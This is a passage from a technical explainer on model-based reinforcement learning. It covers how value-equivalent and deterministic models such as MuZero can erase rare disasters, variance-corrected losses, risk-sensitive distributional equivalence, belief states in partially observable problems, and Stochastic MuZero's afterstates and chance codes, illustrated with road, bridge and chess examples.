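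The result also covers only one step. Suppose the planner considers calling an ambulance after taking the shortcut. The model predicts what an ambulance does for a driver with a dented car, which has little to do with a 1% chance of a serious crash. Planning over many steps does give the right answer if $V$ is exactly the optimal value function and the model's rewards are correct, because $V$ then also satisfies the Bellman equation inside the model. But an agent that already knew the optimal value function would have little need to plan.

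### Averaging states instead of values

Early in training, value estimates are poor, and in many tasks rewards are rare, so a model trained only to predict values has little to learn from. Many recent agents therefore use an auxiliary loss, which trains the model to predict the encoding of the next observation:

$$\big\|\hat f(\varphi(x),a) - \varphi(x')\big\|^2$$

The mean again minimises squared error, and here the mean is the average encoding $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x')]$. The model therefore leads to the value of the average encoding, whereas $f^*$ returns a state whose value matches the average value of the possible next states.

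Suppose a road has a ditch on each side, and the encoding is the car's sideways position: −1 in the left ditch, 0 in the middle of the road and 1 in the right ditch. The value is 10 anywhere on the tarmac and −1,000 in either ditch. On an icy bend the car always slides off, with equal probability to the left or right. The average position is 0, so the model predicts a car in the middle of the road with a value of 10, when the true expected value is −1,000.

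| Outcome on the bend | Average position | Value of the average position | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides off every time, left or right equally often | 0 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Slides off on 1% of trips, left or right equally often | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Slides off on 1% of trips, always to the right | 0.01 | 10 | −0.1 |

A single rare disaster moves the average position only a hundredth of the way to the ditch, so the average is still on the tarmac. The result in the last row therefore doesn't depend on two disasters cancelling out.

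Voelcker and colleagues give the condition for averaging to be harmless:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\varphi(x'))\big] = V\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x')]\big)$$

This holds for every distribution of outcomes only if the value function is affine in the encoding, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the encoding's coordinates plus a constant. In the ditch example, one extra coordinate $d$ is enough, if $d$ is 1 for a car in a ditch and 0 for a car on the road. The value is then $10 - 1{,}010\,d$. When the car always slides off, $d$ averages 1 and the value is −1,000. When it slides off on 1% of trips, $d$ averages 0.01 and the value is −0.1. Both values are correct, although the model still predicts one vector.

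An average encoding can preserve the expected effect of a disaster if the encoder happens to represent it the right way. But Voelcker and colleagues point out that such an encoding can be hard to learn and may not give stable predictions in complex environments.

Agents usually combine the auxiliary loss with a value loss. On the icy bend with a 1% risk, the value loss would be lowest for a position near the edge of the tarmac where the value is −0.1, and the auxiliary loss would be lowest for the middle of the road, so the prediction depends on how the designer scales and weights the two losses. Leaving out the auxiliary loss may not be practical. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it, their agents failed completely on tasks with a simulated humanoid and struggled on those with a simulated dog.

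The choice of error measure can matter as much as the encoding. A model trained to minimize absolute error predicts the median instead of the mean. For the same coordinate $d$, with a ditch on 1% of trips, raising the prediction slightly above 0 increases the absolute error by that amount on 99% of trips and reduces it by the same amount on 1%. The best prediction is therefore 0, and remains 0 until the probability of a ditch reaches one half. Squared error would give a prediction of 0.01 and the correct value of −0.1, but absolute error gives a value of 10. So even with a suitable encoding, a designer removes the rare disaster from the prediction by switching to absolute error, perhaps because it is less sensitive to outliers.

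Deterministic latent planners remain in wide use. TD-MPC, a family of agents for continuous control tasks such as moving simulated bodies, adapts MuZero's value loss and keeps a deterministic model. Voelcker and colleagues based their experiments on its architecture, including a squared-error auxiliary loss for the deterministic version. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) puts the more recent TD-MPC2 under the heading "Convergence Point" in its chapter on world models. Such models are probably popular partly because almost all common reinforcement learning benchmarks are deterministic, as *λ-models* notes, and a model that predicts one next state loses nothing on those benchmarks by leaving out chance.

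### A loss that penalises spread

Replacing the deterministic model with a stochastic one isn't enough if the designer keeps MuZero's kind of loss. Ideally, training would compare the expected value under the model with the expected value in the environment. In practice the training program often draws one next state $\hat x$ from the model, takes one real next state $x'$ from the recordings, and squares the difference between their values. On average, this gives

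$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat x)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(x')\big).$$

The first term is the squared error in the expected value, which is what the designer wants to reduce. The last term comes from randomness in the environment, and the model can't change it. Without this constant, the formula becomes equation 3 in Voelcker and colleagues:

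$$\text{sampled loss} = \text{error in expected value} + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat x)\big)$$

The variance term raises the loss for a model whose predictions vary more, even if the real outcomes vary by exactly that much. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because the model that minimises it may get the expected value wrong.

The effect on a rare disaster can be drastic. Suppose a stochastic model of the fork can predict only the two real outcomes, 10 and −1,000, and has to learn the probability $q$ of the loss. The true probability is 1%. The two terms of equation 3 add up to

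$$1{,}010^2\big[(q-0.01)^2 + q(1-q)\big] = 1{,}010^2\,(0.0001 + 0.98\,q).$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0$. It is about 10,099 for a model with the correct probability and about 102 for a model that leaves out the disaster. Even with perfect data and unlimited training, minimizing this loss would remove the disaster from a model that could represent it exactly. If the model could also predict an intermediate state worth −0.1, the loss would be lowest for predicting that state with certainty, which gives the right average but no spread.

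Drawing more samples from the model helps, but slowly. If the program averages the values of $k$ samples before computing the difference, the variance term shrinks to $1/k$ of its size. At the fork, the best-fitting probability stays at zero until $k$ exceeds 50. With 100 samples it is about 0.5%, still below the 0.6% at which the planner switches to the detour.

Voelcker and colleagues propose a better remedy, which is to estimate the variance from the model's own samples and subtract it:

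$$\text{corrected loss} = \text{sampled loss} - \tfrac{1}{k}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(V(\hat x)\big)$$

This takes at least two samples from the model for each real transition. The program can draw as many as it needs, even though it usually observes only one real outcome. At the fork, the corrected loss is lowest at the true probability of 1%. But the loss still depends only on the model's average prediction, so a model that always predicts −0.1 does equally well.

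MuZero's loss has a second problem, because it also trains the value function. Suppose the stochastic model is perfect, and the program pairs a state from the model with the result of a real trip. When the model produces a crash, the real trip still ended safely 99% of the time, so the crash state gets a target of 10 in those cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. Squared error pulls its value towards the average of these targets, −0.1. The safe state gets the same mixture of targets, so its value also moves towards −0.1. The average is correct, but a search that reached the crash would score it no worse than a safe trip.

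The variance correction also guarantees only the right average over the model's states, so it doesn't solve this second problem. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only to train the model, and training the value function with an ordinary loss that pairs each state with its own successor.

Deterministic models avoid both problems because their predictions have no variance to penalise. *λ-models* had described the bias in value learning as a weakness of MuZero in random environments. In the 2025 paper, Voelcker and colleagues attribute the bias to randomness in the model, and list MuZero's loss as calibrated when the model is deterministic, even if the environment is random. This gives designers a theoretical argument for predicting a single next state per action, at least when they want only the average.

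### Random problems, humanoids and dogs

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems known as Garnets. Each had 50 states, with ten possible successors per state. A temperature setting varied the transitions from almost deterministic to equally likely. They limited the models' capacity so that the models couldn't copy the environment, gave them the true rewards, and measured how well the models predicted the value of a fixed policy.

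The experiments compared a MuZero-style loss, which trains the model and the value function together, with a loss that trains only the model. Both were tested with and without the correction, alongside a baseline model trained to match the transition probabilities. The correction brought no benefit in nearly deterministic problems. As randomness increased, the corrected losses began to outperform the others, and they reliably had the lowest error except in the deterministic problems. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models' predictions were widely spread at the start of training, which produced the bias even without randomness in the environment. The corrected version of this loss still did poorly when randomness was low, because training tended to get stuck.

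In a further test, the researchers let the agent improve its policy on a five-by-five grid with a cliff, where its moves could go in an unintended direction. The results were mostly similar, but the uncorrected MuZero-style loss did surprisingly well in an almost deterministic setting with a very limited model. The researchers measured average returns on the grid and average value errors in the Garnets, but did not separately examine rare, very large losses.

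The larger experiments used seven humanoid and dog control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of physics simulations. Voelcker and colleagues compared a deterministic latent model with a stochastic one that predicts a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. The correction clearly improved the results of the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks. It made less difference to the loss that trained only the model, and less on the dog tasks in general.

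Neither deterministic nor stochastic models did better on every task. The stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues explain that random predictions can make it harder for the agent to exploit errors in its model, as earlier work had found. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model trained with the uncorrected model-only loss did best overall. Even where the correction gave a stochastic model noticeably more spread, its value errors hardly changed.

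The experiments suggest that a good deterministic model is a reasonable choice for controlling a simulated body. They provide less evidence about rare accidents, because the simulator always produces the same outcome for a given state and action. The humanoid results therefore don't show that relying on a single prediction is safe where such accidents can happen.

### Equal averages, different risks

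An agent that maximises expected return has no preference between a guaranteed payment of 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200, as Rawat notes. A value equivalent model can replace the coin flip with the guaranteed payment, and this agent will choose just as well. The replacement is harmful if the agent is supposed to avoid risk.

In the version of the fork where the disaster costs 500, a value equivalent model can represent the shortcut as a guaranteed 4.9, against 4 for the detour. Suppose the designer now sets the planner to maximise the average over the worst 1% of outcomes, a form of CVaR. The true average over those outcomes is −500 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour. But the model no longer contains the loss, so its average for the shortcut is still 4.9, and the planner still takes it.

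Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) studied this problem in general in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, and every policy has a value of 0. An agent that always takes the risky action gets a return uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. In a proper value equivalent model, the same policy always returns 0. An agent that penalizes variance should always choose the other action, but in the model both actions are equally good.

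A proper value equivalent model provably guarantees optimal planning only for objectives that depend on nothing but the expected return. For other objectives, the agent's worst-case loss is at least an amount that rises as the objective puts more weight on bad outcomes. For an agent that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, this amount is 95% of the largest possible return. The loss can be this large because actions with the same expected return can differ greatly in their worst outcomes. For example, if one action always returns 0.95 and another returns 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, both have an expected return of 0.95, but their averages over the worst 5% of outcomes are 0.95 and 0. The bound describes specially constructed environments, so typical losses may be much smaller.

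Kastner and colleagues propose a stricter requirement called distribution equivalence, under which a model must predict the correct distribution of returns for every policy, not just the correct mean. Planning in such a model is optimal for any measure of risk. But a distribution can require infinitely many numbers to describe, so learning to match it exactly isn't feasible.

Their practical version lets the designer choose a short list of statistics, such as the mean and the variance, and requires the model to get those right for every policy. Planning is then optimal for any objective that is a weighted sum of the chosen statistics, plus a constant. Value equivalence is the special case where the list contains only the mean.

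The first tests used three small environments and models trained to match the first two moments of the return, which determine its mean and variance. The planner maximised the average return over the worse half of outcomes. In all three environments, the planner did better with these models than with proper value equivalent ones.

A model that matches only the first two moments of the outcomes could still replace a rare disaster with a rare jackpot. The original shortcut pays 10 on 99% of trips and loses 1,000 on the rest. A lottery that loses 10.2 in 99% of cases and pays 999.8 in the rest has the same mean, −0.1, and the same variance. But the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is −1,000 for the shortcut and −10.2 for the lottery. In these tests, Kastner and colleagues used the worse half of outcomes, which is a much milder criterion than the worst 1%.

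In a second set of tests on a simulated option-trading task, they built on an existing algorithm that learns quantiles of the return, which describe more of the distribution than two moments do. They trained agents for ten levels of risk aversion, with only 10,000 interactions each. Adding a model trained to match the relevant statistics clearly improved the original algorithm at every level stricter than roughly the worst 80% of outcomes. Adding a proper value equivalent model with the same amount of data did not help in the same way, and performance was poor at the stricter levels.

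They also compared their approach with maximum likelihood, the standard method, which trains a model to make the recorded data as probable as possible. With enough data, a large enough model trained this way could learn the full distribution, including the disasters. But maximum likelihood uses a model's limited capacity to fit everything in the data, relevant or not. Their own model's advantage grew when they increased the number of irrelevant dimensions in the trading task from two to six.

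## When the uncertainty comes from what the agent cannot see

An environment can follow fixed rules and still look random to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, one bridge in a hundred might have a hidden crack. If cracked bridges always collapse under a car and the others never do, the outcome is already determined when the car sets off. A deterministic model trained on the agent's records still learns the same average as it would for falling rocks. But the agent can check a bridge for cracks before crossing, whereas it can't observe a rockfall that hasn't happened yet.

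Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls this problem perceptual aliasing, where different situations look alike to the sensors but require different actions. Noisy sensors cause a similar problem, as when a face-recognition program reports the wrong person. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard formal model for both cases. It adds to the Markov decision process a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In the bridge example, the picture is equally probable for both kinds of bridge.

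### Belief states

An agent that can't see the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. A belief state $b$ is a probability distribution over the states of the world. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts where the action leads, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

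Suppose the agent can lower a second camera under the bridge. This camera misses one crack in ten and never reports a crack that isn't there. If the picture shows no crack, the probability of one falls from 1% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.1\%,$$

and the expected reward for the shortcut rises from −0.1 to about 9.

In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) reject storing only the most probable state because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. Storing only that state is especially bad for rare disasters. The bridge's most probable state is always sound, so the agent would cross every time. The full belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that the complete history of actions and observations would add nothing useful to it, provided the agent has the correct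 transition and observation probabilities.

Remembering even one past action can greatly increase an agent's reward. Spaan describes a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. The rewarding action is different in the two states. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always repeats one action gets a total discounted reward of at most 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and get at least 9 − 1 = 8, close to the 10 available to an agent that sees the state.

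Memory helps only with facts that have affected something the agent observed. If no picture depends on the crack, a thousand remembered pictures leave the estimate at 1%. A second picture from below would cut the remaining risk to about 0.01% if the camera misses cracks at random, but would add nothing if it misses them because they lie outside its field of view.

Information also goes out of date. In another of Spaan's examples, a robot moves along a circular corridor with three identical doors. After it detects one door, it can't tell which of the three it has found. Detecting a second door narrows this down, because the gaps between the doors differ. The next move makes the robot's position less certain again, since the length of each move varies and detecting bare corridor does little to locate the robot.

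### Facts that persist and fresh dice rolls

A crack that is there now will still be there in a minute, so successive observations and outcomes share a cause. A model that misses this connection can mispredict a sequence of steps even if it has the right probability for each single step.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the use of persistence with the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one has an expected reward of −45. If the agent then hears the tiger on the left twice in a row, the probability that it is there rises to 97%, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about 6.7. If the agent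 can play indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required difference rises to five.

This works because the tiger stays behind the same door while the agent listens. If the model redraws the tiger's position at every step, each sound is evidence only about an earlier position. The tiger is then always equally likely to be behind either door before the agent opens one, so no amount of listening justifies opening a door.

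The bridge shows the same failure where a rare disaster is at stake. Suppose the picture from below costs 1. An agent that crosses if the picture is clear and otherwise takes the detour earns, on average,

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-1000) + 0.009 \times 4 - 1 \approx 7.9,$$

almost twice the 4 for going straight to the detour. If the model redraws the crack after the inspection, or averages over it, crossing is worth −0.1 whatever the picture shows. Inspecting and then crossing comes to −1.1, so the planner never inspects.

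A MuZero-style model may do better than this if it learns from agents that inspected bridges and acted on the results. Those agents crossed only after clear pictures, so "inspect, cross" averages about 8 in the recordings. This is close to the true value of inspecting, but it results from the confounding that Rezende and colleagues demonstrated in FuzzyBear. A crack that no recorded agent could detect doesn't cause this bias, because it can't have influenced any agent's actions.

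Persistence also changes the tail risk. Suppose 1% of cars have a brake fault that causes a loss of 1,000 on every trip by the shortcut, while the other cars earn 10 per trip. An agent commits one car to ten trips by the shortcut. The table compares the real situation with a model that redraws the fault before each trip.

| Ten trips by the shortcut | Fault persists | Model redraws the fault each trip |
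|---|---|---|
| Average total return | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of at least one loss | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance of ten losses | 1% | $10^{-20}$ |
| Average over the worst 1% of outcomes | −10,000 | about −1,350 |

The redrawing model has the right average and overstates the chance of at least one loss, but it gives the worst case almost no probability. It also leads the planner to miss a good plan, which is to try the shortcut once and switch to the detour after a loss. That plan earns 89.4 on average over ten trips. If the fault changed every time, the planner would learn nothing about the next trip from a successful one, so it would choose ten detours, for a total of 40.

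When a hidden fact doesn't change, a tree search can draw it once at the start of each simulation and keep it fixed until the end. POMCP, a planning method published by Silver and Veness in 2010, works this way. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains that each simulation starts with a state drawn from the current belief, and that the tree has one node for each history of actions and observations. Even if the simulated bridge has a crack, the planner's choice at a node can depend only on what the agent would have seen by then.

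Without this restriction, the planner could choose the best action separately for each simulated bridge, crossing the sound ones and avoiding the others. It would then value its position at 9.94 without any inspection. It would again calculate no benefit from getting a picture, this time because its simulated choices already use the information the picture would provide.

### Chess with the opponent inside the environment

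In ordinary chess, MuZero's search alternates between its own moves and the opponent's. Each reply has its own branch, so the model needs to predict only one next state per move. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a single-player version of chess without those branches, where the agent observes only its own moves and the boards it has to play from. The next board already includes the opponent's reply, so the same move can lead to many different boards. The two-player version is a good control because the rules and the visible board are the same.

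The proposed solution is a model that learns a discrete code for the environment's response. In the first of two training stages, an encoder network receives the states and actions so far, together with the next state, and summarises what is new as an entry from a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook. A decoder network then reconstructs the next state from the earlier states and actions plus this code. Because the decoder already has the past, the code only needs to carry information that the past doesn't determine, which in chess is the opponent's reply. This network is called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. The chess version combines codes from two codebooks, each with 128 entries according to the main text and 64 according to the appendix.

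In the second stage, a transition model learns from sequences that alternate between the agent's actions and these codes. After each action it predicts a probability for every possible code, and after each code it predicts the agent's next move. At both points it also predicts a value, using the final result of the game as the target.

The model receives a code for the opponent's reply before it evaluates the agent's second move. This removes the confounder that caused the trouble in FuzzyBear. Rezende and colleagues had solved that problem by recording the agent's intended action during play. Ozair and colleagues compute their codes from the boards afterwards, so they can use games recorded for other purposes.

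The search tree has branches for both actions and codes. At an action node it uses MuZero's usual rule. At a code node it selects the code $k$ with the highest

$$\hat Q(s,k) + P(k\mid s)\,U(s,k),$$

where $P$ is the learned probability of the code and $U$ is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search revisits it. The designer sets $\hat Q$. In the neutral setting it is 0, and the search visits codes roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The program makes no random draw, and always takes the code with the highest ratio of probability to visits plus one. Ozair and colleagues found that this worked better than random sampling, though with few visits the rule can pass over improbable codes. In the adversarial setting, $\hat Q$ is $-Q(s,k)$, so the search favours replies that are bad for the agent.

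### What happened in single-player chess

All the agents learned from a collection of about 3.5 million human games, without playing any of their own. Their opponents included Stockfish 10, a strong conventional chess program, set to several skill levels and given 15 seconds per move. The researchers also used an agent that played the most probable human move, an agent that looked one move ahead, and two-player MuZero. Each agent played 200 games per match-up, half of them as white. The paper shows win and draw rates in bar charts but doesn't state the percentages in the text.

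Single-player MuZero did far worse than two-player MuZero, a drop that Ozair and colleagues call catastrophic. More search made it weaker, and so did tripling its training. With 1,200 simulations per move, its win rate fell at every Stockfish level. The researchers attribute the failure to the model's incorrect handling of the opponent's unobserved moves. The mechanism is probably the same as in FuzzyBear. Human players capture a queen on a particular square only when the opponent has left one there, so a model that receives the capture but not the opponent's move will associate the capture with a winning position. A deeper search finds more sequences that contain such captures.

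The agents with discrete codes and adversarial search recovered the playing strength of two-player MuZero. The main version, VQHybrid, uses the agent's real moves throughout the search, while a variant called VQPure replaces all but the first with learned codes. VQHybrid and two-player MuZero had similar win rates when they played each other, and they did about equally well against the agent that copied human moves.

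With neutral search, both versions played worse, and more simulations didn't seem to help. So the recovery required both the codes and the information that the opponent is trying to win, which the designers supplied through the sign of $\hat Q$.

### Predicting a maze

The other experiments used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment that the agent sees from a first-person view. A learning agent generated about 101 million episodes of 128 steps each in a small maze with randomly placed apples. Here the hidden facts include the parts of the maze that are out of view and the positions of apples the agent hasn't found.

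Ozair and colleagues gave each model the first 16 frames of a test episode and drew 1,000 possible continuations. They kept the one closest to what really happened and measured its error. A deterministic model trained with squared error did much worse than all the models with random latent variables, because it predicted the mean of the possible outcomes. The model with discrete codes was competitive with models with continuous latent variables at both reconstructing images and predicting many steps ahead.

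This model can in principle keep a hidden fact fixed, because its transition network is a Transformer that receives all the earlier codes in a sequence. If one code places an apple round a corner, later predictions can leave it there. But the error measure rewards a model for including the true future among its 1,000 attempts and hardly tests whether its probabilities are accurate. A model that produced a disaster in 10% of its continuations instead of 1% could get almost the same score. The researchers didn't use the maze model to choose actions, so the evidence for better planning comes from chess.

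### An opponent is not a die

The neutral search treats the opponent's reply as a random event whose probabilities come from past games. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one difficult reply, which 1% of the players in the database found. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the model values the move at 0.98. Against an opponent who always finds the reply, the move is worth −1. The model may have learned the 1% perfectly, but that figure measures how often past players found the reply, not the risk against this opponent.

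Ozair and colleagues attribute the neutral agents' results to the training games, which came from players with a wide range of ratings. Those players' expected behaviour could differ greatly from Stockfish's, especially at its higher levels. An opponent's playing strength is also hidden and persists through a game, so a few excellent replies should raise the estimated chance of another. But the chess models started each search from the current board, which gives little information about the opponent's earlier moves.

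Adversarial search is a reasonable remedy in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The search still uses learned probabilities in its exploration bonus, so at first it may rarely explore a reply that few players in the database chose. On a road, assuming an adversary would make an agent far too cautious. Falling rocks aren't aimed at cars, but a fully adversarial planner would value the shortcut at −1,000 even if the risk were one in a million.

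Hidden cards add a further difficulty because a player's actions reveal information that an opponent can exploit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one of three cards and the betting is public. The betting alone doesn't determine what a position is worth, because a bet from someone who often bluffs suggests different cards than the same bet from someone who never does. A value network therefore also needs the probabilities of each player's possible cards, given what everyone can see. With this public belief state as input, a program can combine limited search with learned values much as it would in chess. Two earlier game-playing systems, ReBeL and Student of Games, work this way.

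### Recent work on search with hidden information

The number of possible hidden states can grow exponentially, so most programs search only a sample of them. *MAPLE* (2026) adapts the chess and Go program AlphaZero to games with hidden information. According to the paper, the sampled states are often far from the true one, which makes the evaluations inaccurate or inconsistent. MAPLE trains a network to relate a player's observations to the true state and to distinguish that state from other possible ones. Better samples should improve play on average, but they may still leave out a dangerous state that is also unlikely.

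A sample also has to be consistent. In dou dizhu, a card game for three, each player has to reason about the other two players' hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains a belief model that produces a complete deal by assigning the unseen cards one at a time, based on the history of the game and the cards already assigned. If a planner instead redrew the cards for every move, an opponent could play an ace that an earlier step had placed in someone else's hand.

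Other methods learn the rules of the game as well. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) adapts MuZero so that an agent can plan from its own observations without a simulator. Its search covers all histories compatible with the public information. *SkyNet* (2026) makes a smaller change. It treats MuZero's latent state as an implicit belief and trains it with extra outputs that predict the outcome of the game. This avoids the computation that explicit beliefs require. But the search algorithm stays the same, so its tree still has no separate branch for each possible observation.

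*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) presents Pinductor, a method that uses a language model to help build a world model from observations alone, then plans over a belief made up of sampled states. The researchers compared it with a method that had access to the hidden states while learning, and tuned the planner's exploration setting separately for each. The best setting was 0 for the method with access and 1 for Pinductor. The researchers' explanation is that Pinductor needs to explore to find out which state it is in.

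## Stochastic MuZero's afterstates and chance nodes

Stochastic MuZero learns its discrete codes together with the rest of its model, from games it plays itself, whereas Ozair and colleagues learned theirs in a separate stage and trained their chess agents on recorded human games. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues developed Stochastic MuZero in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) for environments that are random, partially observed, or so complex that they look random to an agent with limited capacity. A predecessor, Nondeterministic MuZero (Willkens and Pollack, 2021), treats chance as an extra player in two-player games with random events.

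### Splitting a transition in two

In MuZero, one network takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Stochastic MuZero does this in two steps. The agent's action first leads to an afterstate, which is the situation after the agent has acted and before chance has responded. The environment's response then turns the afterstate into the next state:

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\;a_t\;}\; as_t \;\xrightarrow{\;c_{t+1}\;}\; s_{t+1}$$

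The first step is deterministic. The second depends on a chance outcome $c_{t+1}$, whose probability depends on the afterstate.

Schrittwieser (2022) illustrates this with backgammon in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The afterstate is the board after one player moves and before the other rolls the dice. At the fork, the afterstate would be the car after it has turned onto the shortcut and before anything has happened to it.

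The afterstate and the chance outcome together determine the next state, so each network in the model can return a single output for each input, as in MuZero. Unlike MuZero's model, this one also predicts how likely each chance outcome is, and the planner can follow the outcomes separately.

### Five functions and an encoder

Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, writes the model as five functions. With the step numbers used above for MuZero, they are:

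- The representation function turns the observations so far into a latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
- The prediction function returns a policy and a value for a latent state, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.
- The afterstate dynamics function applies an action, $as^k = \varphi(s^k, a^{k+1})$.
- The afterstate prediction function returns a probability for each chance code and a value for the afterstate, $\sigma^k, Q^k = \psi(as^k)$.
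- The dynamics function applies a chance code and returns the reward and the next latent state, $r^{k+1}, s^{k+1} = g(as^k, c^{k+1})$.

The first two functions serve the same purpose as in MuZero. The next two are new, and the dynamics function takes an afterstate and a code instead of a state and an action.

The program isn't given a list of the environment's random events, so it has to learn its own codes for them. During training, an additional network called the encoder takes the next observation as input and outputs the code for what happened. The next observation isn't available during planning, so the planner uses the probabilities $\sigma^k$ in place of the encoder.

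The codes come from a codebook of one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. According to *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), all the experiments used 32 codes. The encoder outputs 32 numbers, $c^e$, and the program selects the nearest one-hot vector. The squared distance from $c^e$ to the vector with its 1 in position $i$ is $1 + \|c^e\|^2 - 2c^e_i$, so the nearest vector has its 1 in the position of the largest number in $c^e$. Training changes which code the encoder assigns to each observation, but not the codebook.

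Ozair and colleagues' model used a decoder to reconstruct the next board from the code. Stochastic MuZero doesn't need one, as Guei notes. Its dynamics function receives the code, so errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies also train the encoder, which learns to distinguish outcomes that affect those predictions. A crash on the shortcut changes the result by 1,010 points, so training strongly favours giving it a separate code. The encoder would not learn separate codes for different sky colours unless they helped to predict rewards or actions.

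Selecting a code makes the encoder hard to train. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in a number would affect the loss. A small change in $c^e$ usually doesn't change which code is selected, so the exact gradient is zero and the encoder would learn nothing. The program therefore uses an approximation called a straight-through estimator, which selects a code as usual but computes the gradient as if selection had left $c^e$ unchanged. *Stochastic muzero*, an independent re-implementation, also adds random noise to the encoder's output during training, so it sometimes selects a code other than the highest-scoring one. The method works well enough in games, but it doesn't guarantee that a rare event gets its own code.

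### The chance loss

Stochastic MuZero keeps MuZero's losses for rewards, values and policies, and adds a chance loss, which Schrittwieser's post gives as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^Q(z_{t+k}, Q^k) \;+\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^\sigma(c_{t+k+1}, \sigma^k) \;+\; \beta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| c_{t+k+1} - c^e_{t+k+1} \big\|^2$$

As in MuZero, the program follows each recorded run for $K = 5$ steps.

The first term trains the afterstate's value, $Q^k$. Its target $z_{t+k}$ is the same as for the state before the action, but the afterstate includes the action, so $Q^k$ estimates how good that action is. For the shortcut, squared error would bring $Q^k$ to the average, −0.1.

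The second term trains the code probabilities. If the crash has a code of its own and the model gives it a probability $q$, the average loss on the shortcut is

$$-0.99\ln(1-q) - 0.01\ln q,$$

which is lowest at the true value, $q = 0.01$. A model that ruled out the crash would have an infinite loss. This is very different from the uncorrected loss that Voelcker and colleagues analysed, which was lowest when the model left the crash out. But the pressure towards the right number is weak. At $q = 0.005$ the loss is 0.058 instead of 0.056, although an error of that size makes the planner take the shortcut.

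The third term, the commitment cost, pulls the encoder's raw output towards the selected code, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly. Mononofu's pseudocode omits this term, so someone working only from the pseudocode will miss it.

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 trips by the shortcut, ten of which ended in a crash. For those ten, the encoder outputs the crash code, which goes into the dynamics function, and the training targets for the resulting state come from the same trip. The crash state is therefore trained towards −1,000 and the safe state towards 10. As long as the encoder gives the two outcomes different codes, this avoids the mixed-up targets that MuZero's usual loss gives a stochastic model.

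For 2048, Stochastic MuZero compresses large value targets with a hyperbolic transformation. Averaging the compressed targets and converting the result back generally gives a different value from averaging the originals, and can give a rare large loss too little weight. This could distort the value of an afterstate, whose targets come from many different outcomes. It matters less for the state that follows a chance code, if the code stands for a single outcome.

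### One search, simulation by simulation

The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. A decision node represents a state and branches on the agent's actions, and the search selects one with MuZero's formula. A chance node represents an afterstate and branches on the codes, and the search draws one at random from the probabilities $\sigma^k$.

The single-decision fork is too simple to show what this adds, so suppose that after the shortcut the agent also chooses whether to drive on or call an ambulance. After a safe trip, driving on gives a total of 10, and a needless call reduces this to −10. After a crash, driving on leads to a loss of 1,000, but calling an ambulance limits the loss to 300. Suppose also that the model has learned these numbers and that its values are based on a sensible second choice.

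The program first encodes the current situation as the root, a decision node with branches for the shortcut and the detour. If the first simulation selects the shortcut, $\varphi$ computes the afterstate, and $\psi$ returns probabilities of 99% for the safe code and 1% for the crash code, along with a value of $0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-300) = 6.9$. The program stores these in a new chance node and passes 6.9 back to the root without drawing a code yet.

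The next simulation that takes the shortcut reaches the chance node and draws a code, most likely the safe one. The function $g$ then returns the state after a safe trip, $f$ gives it a value of 10, and the program adds a decision node. The shortcut's average value is now $(6.9 + 10)/2 = 8.45$.

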